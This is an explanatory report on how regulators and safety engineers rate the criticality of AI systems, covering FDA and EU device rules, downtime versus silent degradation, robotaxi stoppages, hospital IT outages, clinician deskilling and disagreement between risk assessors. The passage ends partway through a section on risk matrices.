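The FDA makes a similar distinction between functions that act autonomously. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks lower in criticality than starting orders for thrombolytic drugs, which dissolve clots, in a patient with a stroke. Some strokes are caused by bleeding rather than a clot, and in those patients a thrombolytic can be fatal.

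Risk rises as a function moves up either axis, but the FDA has no formula for combining the two. The insulin advice could have worse consequences, but the antibiotic prescription involves more independent action, so the grid can't be used to decide which needs more assurance. For cars, ISO 26262 combines its ratings into a single level that can be used to make such decisions.

#### When information becomes an instruction

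According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA thinks an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the output less directive. For example, "Your symptoms match a heart attack, and most people with them need treatment within the hour" contains no instruction, but few readers would take it as background information.

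The criticality of a conversation can also change as it goes on. A patient might ask what a drug does, then mention some side effects, and a few replies later receive advice to stop taking it. The agency is therefore considering whether to judge conversational devices on how real conversations are likely to develop. A developer who tested only single questions and answers could miss the most critical reply.

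Underestimating and overestimating urgency can both do harm. A tool that is too slow to send people to hospital delays their care. Sending everyone avoids that error but fills emergency departments, frightens people who are well, and leads users to ignore the tool.

#### Why patient-facing functions may rank higher

The FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than the same functions for professionals, because patients may be less able to tell whether an output is reliable. If an output wrongly lists two drugs as safe together, a pharmacist may notice the error, but a patient at home probably doesn't know enough to notice it, and nobody else reads the output before the patient acts on it. Arnold & Porter note that the agency raises the same question about generalists using a tool in a specialist's field.

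Clinical expertise doesn't help catch errors in some outputs. For example, a doctor cannot look at a blood sample and see that a program has misreported its potassium level. Crowell & Moring report that the FDA may therefore place measurement, signal-processing and laboratory-test functions higher on the consequences axis, even though these functions don't direct any action.

If the FDA moves a function up the consequences axis because doctors cannot check its output, the axis mixes severity with likelihood. A wrong potassium level does the same harm to a patient whether or not the doctor had a way to check it, but an error that cannot be checked is more likely to reach the patient. A high position could then mean either that an error would be severe or that it would be hard to catch. Developers would need to know which, because better displays and second readings can make errors easier to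 catch but cannot make a stroke less serious.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. She reasons that harm from wrong outputs becomes more likely as human oversight decreases. That holds, all else being equal, but independence does not measure how often a program is wrong. A supervised program that constantly makes mistakes could injure more people than an autonomous one that rarely does. The autonomous program still ranks higher on the FDA's grid, which makes sense for a scale of criticality.

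The agency suggests matching the amount of testing before sale and monitoring afterwards to a function's place on the grid. It would judge the finished device in its intended use, not the foundation model inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI should be assured the same way. The paper is mostly about products that do not exist yet. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics points to one near-exception, UpDoc, which contains a language model and was cleared by the FDA in December 2025. According to Innolitics, the language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the treatment.

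### What critics want changed

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, supports having two axes but objects to several of their features.

The Chamber's most practical complaint is that neither manufacturers nor reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a device on the scale. It agrees that a disclaimer does not make an instruction less directive, but this only tells developers what won't work. The Chamber wants positive criteria, with worked examples from different areas of medicine. Without them, two companies could describe similar products differently and face different requirements. This is a fair criticism of a scale that treats directiveness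 as a continuum and then divides it into named positions.

The Chamber also fears cliff edges, where a small difference in how a device is described leads to a large difference in what its maker has to do. Companies might then design products around the boundaries rather than the actual risk. Every scale with classes has this problem to some extent, and the FDA has not yet said how much its requirements would change from one region of the grid to the next. Covington likewise finds no indication of how much scrutiny each region would bring, or of how the grid relates to Classes I to III. The Chamber does not want the grid to become a second classification system by default. It wants the grid to guide risk management and the choice of evidence, while existing law continues to determine a device's class and route to market.

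The Chamber argues that the FDA should not presume a tool is higher risk just because its user is a patient. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The example is sound, but it also supports much of the FDA's reasoning, since the first tool is safer because a doctor reviews its output before anyone acts on it. The Chamber proposes tracing the path from output to action, including who reviews the output and how urgent the action is. This would be more accurate than a general rule about patients, but it would take more work and depend on developers being honest about what users do.

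Doctors and hospitals are more concerned about who answers for mistakes. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing them are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. ATA Action, a telemedicine group, also called for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). If clinicians are badly placed to evaluate a tool, any scale that gives it a lower rating because a clinician supervises it may overstate how much that supervision catches.

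The American Medical Association, the country's largest organisation of doctors, has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI that protects patients and still supports responsible innovation. Lenz objects that the FDA does not explain how developers should write design requirements for a device with such varied outputs. She thinks this question should arguably come before risk and testing.

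### Rule 11 in Europe

The European Union sorts medical devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can generally declare for themselves that a Class I device meets the rules. From Class IIa upwards, they need a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU government has authorised to check products.

Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software. If the software provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, its class depends on the harm those decisions may cause:

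- Class III if the harm may be death or an irreversible deterioration in health;
- Class IIb if it may be a serious deterioration or a surgical operation;
- Class IIa in all other cases.

Software that monitors the body's processes is in Class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in Class I.

Much of this software was in Class I under the older European rules, so manufacturers could sell it without an outside check. The EU has since given them more time to adapt. Software that was legally on sale under the old rules and now needs certification by a notified body can generally stay on the market until the end of 2028 if its manufacturer applied in time and does not change it significantly.

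Rule 11 is stricter than the IMDRF grid in one respect, because its wording does not lower the class of software whose information a clinician interprets before a decision is made. Almost any decision about a dangerous disease "may" cause death, so on a literal reading much software is in Class III. The EU's guidance is less strict and maps IMDRF Category IV to Class III, Category III to Class IIb, and Categories I and II to Class IIa. Even the lowest-risk diagnostic software therefore needs assessment by a notified body. Class I is left with products such as an app that calculates fertile days for a couple hoping to conceive.

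In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the regulation, including changes to Rule 11 that would put more software in lower classes.

### How the EU AI Act uses these classes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on other EU laws to classify products rather than on a severity scale of its own. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is "high-risk" if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product. Medical AI in Class IIa or above meets both conditions, and Rule 11 puts nearly all diagnostic software in those classes. The Act also lists uses that are high-risk in themselves, such as sorting patients by urgency in emergency care.

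The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. Class IIa and Class III software get the same "high-risk" label, which, according to the Act's preamble, does not mean the product is high-risk under device law. Requirements therefore increase sharply between Classes I and IIa, where developers normally become subject to both assessment by a notified body and the AI Act's high-risk duties.

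The Act handles transport differently. Its first annex puts medical devices in Section A, where the Act's duties apply directly, and the laws on cars, trains, ships and civil aviation in Section B, where almost none of them do. The Act instead amends those transport laws to make the Commission take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules. The maker of a neural network that brakes a car still answers to vehicle regulators under vehicle law. But a safety component that manages road traffic is on the list of high-risk uses, so its developer has to follow the Act directly and can have more duties under it than the developer of an AI that drives a car.

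The 2024 text applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Commission's December 2025 proposal on medical devices would move these devices to Section B, so medical AI would be treated the same way as AI in cars.

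### One sepsis alert on every scale

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to die if treatment comes late. A hospital ward might use a program that reads each patient's temperature, heart rate and blood results and warns staff when sepsis looks likely. A doctor would then examine the patient and decide whether to give antibiotics.

| Scale | Rating of the alert | What could change it |
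|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | Class C | Class A, if the ward's other checks keep the risk acceptable |
| IMDRF grid | Category III of IV | II if it only informs the doctor, IV if it makes the diagnosis |
| FDA device class | Class II | No class, if the software is not legally a device |
| FDA's two axes | Severe consequences; information that directs an action | Non-directive, if it shows only a score |
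| EU Rule 11 | Class IIb under the guidance | Class III on a literal reading |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | Not high-risk as a product, if it were in Class I |

The FDA's two axes are for generative AI, so the fourth row assumes that a language model writes the warning. The third row follows the FDA's April 2024 decision to authorise Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool for sepsis, and put that type of device in Class II. Other American hospitals have used sepsis alerts that are built into their records software and never went through FDA review.

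Sepsis counts as potentially fatal on all these scales, but their ratings of the alert range from moderate to the highest available. The alert is in the same American class as a powered wheelchair, but on the literal reading of Rule 11 it would be in the same European class as a pacemaker. Much of the difference comes from how each scale accounts for the doctor's role. Rule 11 bases the class on the worst harm the doctor's decision could cause, while the IMDRF grid gives a lower category because the doctor makes the decision.

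Under IEC 62304, an alert for a disease that can kill almost always falls into Class A or Class C, because Class B is for injuries that are not serious. The alert may be in Class A if the developer can show that nurses' regular observations would catch the patients it misses. Otherwise it is in Class C. That evidence can become outdated, because nurses who have worked with the alert for a year may check patients less often.

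The ratings depend on what the hospital connects the alert to, and none of them depends on how accurate the alert is. If the hospital lets the program order the first dose of antibiotics by itself, no doctor is there to catch a false alarm, so Class A no longer applies. The program now treats a critical condition, which puts it in IMDRF Category IV and, under the European guidance, in Class III. On the FDA's activity axis it moves to fully autonomous action. Its status under the AI Act stays the same, because it was already high-risk when it only showed a warning.

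## What does it cost when an AI system stops or gets worse?

The severity scales in transport and medicine rate how much harm a failure could do. Organisations that run computer systems often also rank those systems by how long people can manage without them. This works for failures that everybody notices, but an AI system can keep running while its output gets worse, and counting lost hours leaves out the resulting harm.

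### Ranking systems by downtime

The ranking starts with a business impact analysis. Planners list the organisation's activities, work out which systems each activity needs, and estimate the damage after an hour, a day and a week without each system. They then set a maximum tolerable downtime, the length of time after which the damage becomes unacceptable. The recovery time target must be shorter, because staff still have to catch up after the system comes back. If a hospital laboratory can tolerate four hours without its results software, and staff need one hour to enter the results they wrote on paper, the technicians have three hours to restore the software.

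Planners then group systems into service tiers with similar targets. A hospital might use tiers like these (the examples and targets are invented):

| Tier | Example | Recovery time target | Availability target | Downtime allowed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient records | 15 minutes | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| 2 | Operating theatre schedule | 2 hours | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| 3 | Staff training website | 2 days | 99% | 88 hours |

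Availability is the share of time that a system is working. A year has 8,760 hours, so a system with 99.9% availability can be down for about 8.8 hours a year. That downtime could come as a single outage or as about a minute and a half every day. Only the single outage would miss the theatre schedule's two-hour recovery target, so planners need a recovery target as well as an availability target.

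An AI system is often less available than its own server because it also depends on other systems. Suppose a sepsis alert needs the hospital network, the records system and the computer that runs the model, and each is available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are up at once only 0.999³ ≈ 99.7% of the time, which leaves about 26 hours of downtime a year.

*Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018) sets out a broader method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a bulletin, NIST (2018) called earlier guidance on which systems to put first "high-level and scattered". Analysts using the model rank an organisation's programs, then the systems each program needs, then the components of those systems, and finally review the three rankings together. For the sepsis alert, they would start from the hospital's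 aim of treating patients who are getting worse and work down to parts such as the feed that delivers blood results. If a laboratory changes the units in that feed, the alert may keep running with the wrong numbers.

The definition Myerson quotes in *How criticality analysis benefits from an entropy engineer* covers systems that get worse as well as those that stop, because it ranks systems by the impact of their "inadequate operation or loss". A tier defined by hours of downtime covers only the loss. Monitoring software usually counts a system as available if it responds, so it can report 100% availability for an alert that has missed patients for two months.

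### Two formulas for the cost of failure

The yearly cost of outages is:

outages per year × hours per outage × cost per hour

The yearly cost of silent degradation is:

episodes per year × time to detection × harm per unit of time

An outage does harm until someone repairs the system, and engineers usually start work on it within minutes. Degradation can go unnoticed for much longer, and it does harm the whole time. Strictly, the second formula should also include the time from noticing the problem to fixing it or switching the system off.

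How long a fault goes undetected depends largely on how often people check. If a hospital audits an alert every 120 days, faults start at random times, and audits never miss them, a fault will go undetected for 60 days on average. Monthly audits would reduce this to 15 days and cut the expected harm by three quarters, without making the model any more accurate.

The second formula also assumes that harm continues at a steady rate. If performance declines gradually, the formula underestimates the harm from late detection. Suppose an alert misses no extra patients at first, but the weekly number of extra misses then rises steadily by half a patient each week. After T weeks it has missed ½ × 0.5 × T² extra patients, which is 16 after eight weeks and 64 after sixteen, so doubling the time to detection quadruples the harm.

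An outage can also do more harm per hour as it continues. Staff can often work on paper for an hour with little trouble, but by the end of a day they may have lost track of test results. Planners set a maximum tolerable downtime partly because an hourly average doesn't show this increase.

### A scheduling model and a sepsis alert

A hypothetical hospital has two AI systems. One schedules operations and is down for 10 hours a year. Each hour costs $20,000 in idle staff and cancelled operations, so its outages cost $200,000 a year. It also misses its 99.9% availability target, which allows only 8.8 hours of downtime a year.

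The other system is a sepsis alert that never goes down. After nurses start recording temperatures differently, it misses two more patients a week than before. Nobody notices for 60 days, and by then it has missed about 17 extra patients.

| System | Downtime in the year | Cost of outages | Extra patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre scheduler | 10 hours | $200,000 | 0 |
| Sepsis alert | 0 hours | $0 | About 17 |

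The scheduler ranks first by both downtime and the cost of outages. To compare its outages with the alert's fault in money, the hospital has to put a value on the harm to the 17 patients the alert missed. Not all of them will come to harm, because a doctor or nurse may spot the infection anyway. The alert's fault costs more than the scheduler's outages if the hospital values the average harm per missed patient at more than about $11,700.

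The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of safety rules. At $13 million, the sepsis alert's failure is the costlier one if more than about one in 1,100 of the patients it misses dies as a result. Sepsis is dangerous enough that the real proportion would probably be well above that. Hospitals that don't want to put a price on deaths can keep two lists, one in dollars and one in patients, and the alert will still be at the top of the second.

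The alert might have done less harm if it had stopped completely. Suppose it normally gives the first warning for ten patients a week. If it stopped and everyone knew, nurses could check patients more often and might catch nine of the ten in time. The hospital would then miss one patient a week, compared with two under the silent fault. This assumes nurses have the time and skill to take over.

The example understates the harm from a scheduler failure, because cancelled operations can hurt patients as well as cost money. A scheduler can also get worse without anyone noticing, for example by underestimating how long operations take, so that the last patient on the list keeps getting sent home. A fair comparison would apply both formulas to both systems.

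### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

The consequences of a driverless car stopping depend on where it stops. The car usually responds to a fault by entering a safe state, but if that means stopping in a traffic lane, other drivers have to avoid it.

#### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo's robotaxis stopped mid-ride and disrupted traffic (Mijares Torres, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, 2025).

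Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a car sometimes also asks for a confirmation check before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for replies and added to the congestion.

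A small overload can cause long waits. If a remote team can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive (invented figures), the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes. On an ordinary day, with 30 requests a minute, the same team would keep up. A test of one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem.

The robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points to pictures of this and notes that staff may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam. That is difficult for an operator whose system treats each car as independent. The formula for outage cost has the same weakness if it multiplies the cost of one stopped car by the number of cars, because a hundred cars that stop together in one district can block roads that would stay open if the cars were scattered.

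Waymo told the fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the company was updating its software to give cars more context about regional power cuts. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could cut power and phone networks in the same way, while ambulances and fire engines need clear roads.

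#### Wuhan, March 2026

In a larger failure, robotaxis from the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the first reports at 8:57 p.m. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters (2026). Police blamed a suspected system failure and reported no injuries.

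凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article written 100 days later, gives a more specific cause. The cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimum risk strategy", and they stopped where they were. Several drivers behind them could not avoid a collision. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped suddenly on an elevated ring road. The 凤凰网科技 article reports that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Neither the emergency button nor the phone in the back seat brought help, and traffic police eventually got the passenger out.

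Each car stopped when it lost its connection, as designed. The designers had in effect treated a stopped car as safe wherever it stopped, but a stopped car on a fast elevated road is a hazard. One lost connection also affected many cars at once, much as a single cause can make two flight computers fail.

The outage disrupted Baidu's business for far longer than it disrupted traffic. Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan, and on 9 July most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, requires the onboard system to respond sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. To comply, Baidu would need cars that can reach a suitable stopping place without the cloud.

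#### The Cruise pullover, October 2023

Pulling over can also be the wrong response. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over with the woman underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), causing serious further injuries.

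California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, while the cars in Wuhan needed to get off the road. A car programmed always to respond in one of these ways will sometimes do the wrong thing. To respond correctly, a car has to determine what it has hit, where it is and what is coming up behind it, possibly just after a fault has damaged its sensors or cut its connection. Engineers who call a system safe because it can always stop therefore need to show that it can still find a suitable place to stop after such a fault.

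### The CrowdStrike outage in hospitals

Hospitals must keep treating patients when their computers fail. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a computer security company, crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. The crash shows what can happen when software used by many hospitals stops working in them all at once, although it was not an AI failure.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego measured the effects of the CrowdStrike outage by regularly probing the internet-facing parts of hospital networks, including the standard interfaces for exchanging patient data, and recording which ones stopped responding. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that the outage interrupted digital services at at least 759 US hospitals. More than a fifth of the outages the researchers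 observed involved services that patients or their carers use directly.

The method can detect that a service has stopped but not why, and Microsoft's Azure cloud service also had an outage that night. It misses systems that can't be seen from the internet, such as a bedside computer. It also can't show whether any patient was harmed, because a ward that switched smoothly to paper looks the same from outside as one that didn't.

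Digital Health Insights estimates the cost to the healthcare industry at close to $2 billion. An estimate like this can help hospitals decide how much to spend on backups. But like the scheduler's $200,000, it measures money, so it can't be used to rank hospital systems by how much their loss endangers patients.

Technicians had to repair many of the affected computers by hand, which lengthened the outage. A recovery time target that assumes engineers can fix one server remotely is of little use when technicians have to repair every computer in the building in person.

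An outage of this kind could also disable an AI tool and its backup together. If the records system goes down, the sepsis alert stops, and nurses also lose the electronic chart where they would look for the same signs of infection, though a paper chart would still work. A hospital that plans to rely on its staff as the backup for the alert should therefore check what information they would have during the outage.

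### What happens to doctors' skills when they use AI

People can take over from a failed system only if they can still do the work. If they lose skill while they rely on the system, each hour of downtime does more harm the longer they have relied on it.

The best-known evidence for this in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that could become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancer. AI tools can help doctors find adenomas by marking suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

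Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The tool then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, as part of a randomised trial. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the tool.

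The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, per examination after the change as before (0.063 and 0.062). They found six cancers before and eight after. The study therefore provides no direct evidence that they missed more of the most dangerous growths, but it was too small to rule that out.

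#### Other explanations for the Polish result

The study's main weakness is its timing. The clinics did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. This may have changed which patients came as well as how many.

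Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching the screen less actively because they had become used to prompts. The result would be the same for a patient examined during an outage, but a habit should be easier to correct than lost skill.

The results from days when the doctors used the AI tool are also hard to interpret. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, a higher rate than on days without it but lower than the 28.4% before the tool was introduced. Lost skill could explain this if the tool only partly made up for it. A heavier workload could explain it equally well, because it would lower detection both with and without the tool.

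The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among 14 male doctors, though the men's drop was small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

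#### Studies that found no decline

Two later studies did not find the same effect. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre in Japan for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Among the 4,712 patients analysed, detection without AI did not decline. However, doctors may have improved through practice over those three years, which could hide a loss. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the group wrote that studies of deskilling differ too much to allow firm conclusions.

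*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because this measure does not need a laboratory result.

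| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

While using the tool, the less experienced doctors performed significantly better than in the first phase, and the other group did not change significantly. After the tool was removed, neither group differed significantly from its first-phase performance. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so that group's result is less certain than one would expect from the total number of patients.

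In the Polish study, doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others. The doctors in the Norwegian study had stopped using it altogether, and may have had time to recover their old habits. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling, if it is real, could fade once the tool is gone. A sudden outage is closer to the Polish case, because it also takes the tool away from people who were using it the day before. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre, raises the same concern about cyberattacks and IT failures.

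#### Putting reliance into the cost of an outage

If reliance on AI caused all of the Polish decline, a clinic that performs 50 colonoscopies a day would find adenomas in about three fewer patients on each day without the tool than it did before buying it. If workload caused the decline, the figure could be zero. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, and the evidence comes from one medical task. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

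van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, don't think the result is a reason to give up AI. They call the change "skill reallocation": doctors practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and can give more attention to other parts of the examination. In their view this becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need if the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

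Those records would also improve the estimate of an outage's impact. A hospital could replace the guess in its business impact analysis with the measured difference between the two kinds of session, and update that figure each year as its staff's reliance on the tool changes.

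## Do different assessors reach the same judgement?

All of these scales depend on an assessor's estimate of a failure's consequences. If two competent teams rate the same hazard differently, at least one of them is wrong, and a developer who relies on the wrong rating will do too much or too little assurance work.

### How developers rate their own systems

In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues asked people who build autonomous systems to rate how critical their applications were, using aviation's five classes. Of the 97 who answered, 45% chose catastrophic or hazardous, 39% chose major, 8% chose minor and 8% did not know.

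The 45% depends heavily on who answered. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, mailing lists and conferences, and by contacting people who had written research papers. About 40% of respondents worked in space, 16% in aviation, 13% in the military and 9% in the car industry, and the researchers were not surprised that such a group reported high criticality. As an invented example, if 60% of the space, aviation and military respondents and 15% of everyone else chose the top two classes, the overall share would be about 46%. If those three industries made up 31% of respondents instead of 69%, the same answers would give 29%. However, the researchers' earlier survey had far more car engineers, a third of the total, and still found 46% at high criticality. It used different levels, so the two figures are hard to compare.

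Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues collected the answers between April and June 2019, earlier than the publication date suggests. Machine learning then accounted for only 12% of the autonomous components that respondents described. Some respondents qualified for the survey because they used a particular software design method, whether or not their system was autonomous. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how critical today's AI systems are. It also can't show whether the ratings were right, because each person rated their own project and nobody rated it a second time.

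### Twelve experts and two hazards

In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) measured agreement by giving three groups of four car-safety practitioners the same two hazardous events. Eight of the 12 practitioners had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262. The events involved a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button, and no steering wheel or pedals. Each group discussed the events and agreed on a severity, exposure and controllability rating for each, which together give the ASIL.

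They did this four times, and the researchers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, the researchers also handed out rules for rating severity and controllability, based on factors such as the pod's speed and the distance to the obstacle.

| Round | Rules | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
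| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Groups still differed | A, A and A |

The largest gap was in round 2, where one group thought the collision needed no special safety requirements (QM) and the other two put it one level below the top (ASIL C). All three groups gave the injuries the highest severity rating, S3. At that severity, the other two ratings must add up to 6 for ASIL C but to no more than 3 for QM. The groups therefore disagreed widely about how often the situation would arise, whether anyone could avoid the collision, or both.

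The rules did not help much. The groups disagreed more about controllability after receiving the rules, possibly because they interpreted them differently. In round 4 all three groups gave the braking event ASIL A, although one had rated its severity a class higher than the others. An agreed ASIL can hide this sort of disagreement, which may reappear when the design changes.

This was a small study of an unusual vehicle. Controllability is hard to apply to a pod with no driver, because a rater has to decide whether to count a passenger who reaches the stop button or a cyclist who swerves. Engineers rating a familiar fault in an ordinary car might agree more often. But the groups reached their ratings by discussion, which probably removed some differences between individuals.

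*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. The paper covers 3,000 hazard analyses from car-industry projects, all concerning vehicles that produce unintended drive force. Two trained safety engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. But the two reviewers were checking ratings from earlier workshops, and it is easier to accept an existing rating than to arrive at the same one from scratch. The figure is also not corrected for chance agreement. Two reviewers who each randomly put 80% of cases in QM and 20% in ASIL A would agree 68% of the time, and the SAFARI ratings are heavily skewed towards QM.

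Wu and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the rating. Nine models wrote plausible descriptions of the hazards, but the best, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.261 out of 1 for its ASIL ratings, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. When the models had to write out their reasoning first, the share of ASIL A, B and C cases they wrongly rated QM rose from 15% to 41%. Errors in the risk ratings came mainly from misjudging controllability. Newer models may do better, but a company that used one of these nine for a second opinion would often have been falsely reassured.

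The two studies are limited evidence about a method that the whole car industry uses. They don't show how well clinicians agree when they use risk matrices, or lawyers when they apply the AI Act's categories. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) gives reason to expect disagreement about the matrices. It quotes an international standard on risk assessment that lists "significant variation between raters" among the limitations of risk matrices. Britain's National Health Service nevertheless expects its matrix to give consistent results when staff from different professions use it. The AI Act requires less estimation for medical products, but assessors who disagree about whether software is in Class I or IIa also disagree about whether the high-risk duties apply.

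### Why a risk matrix can rank hazards wrongly

Assessors who agree with each other can still rank hazards wrongly. A risk matrix is a grid of frequency against severity, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox proved that such a grid cannot always put hazards in the right order. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument.

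Cox defines risk as frequency times severity. Hazards with equal risk then lie on a curve that slopes downwards across the grid, because a rarer hazard must be more severe to carry the same risk. Cell edges are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve. If a cell rated low shares an edge with one rated high, the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge has part of the low cell above it and part of the high cell below it. Some hazards in the low cell therefore carry more risk than some in the high cell.

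Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard is a high risk if both are high, a low risk if both are low, and a medium risk otherwise.

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Risk (frequency × severity) | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent but mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| Rare but severe | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

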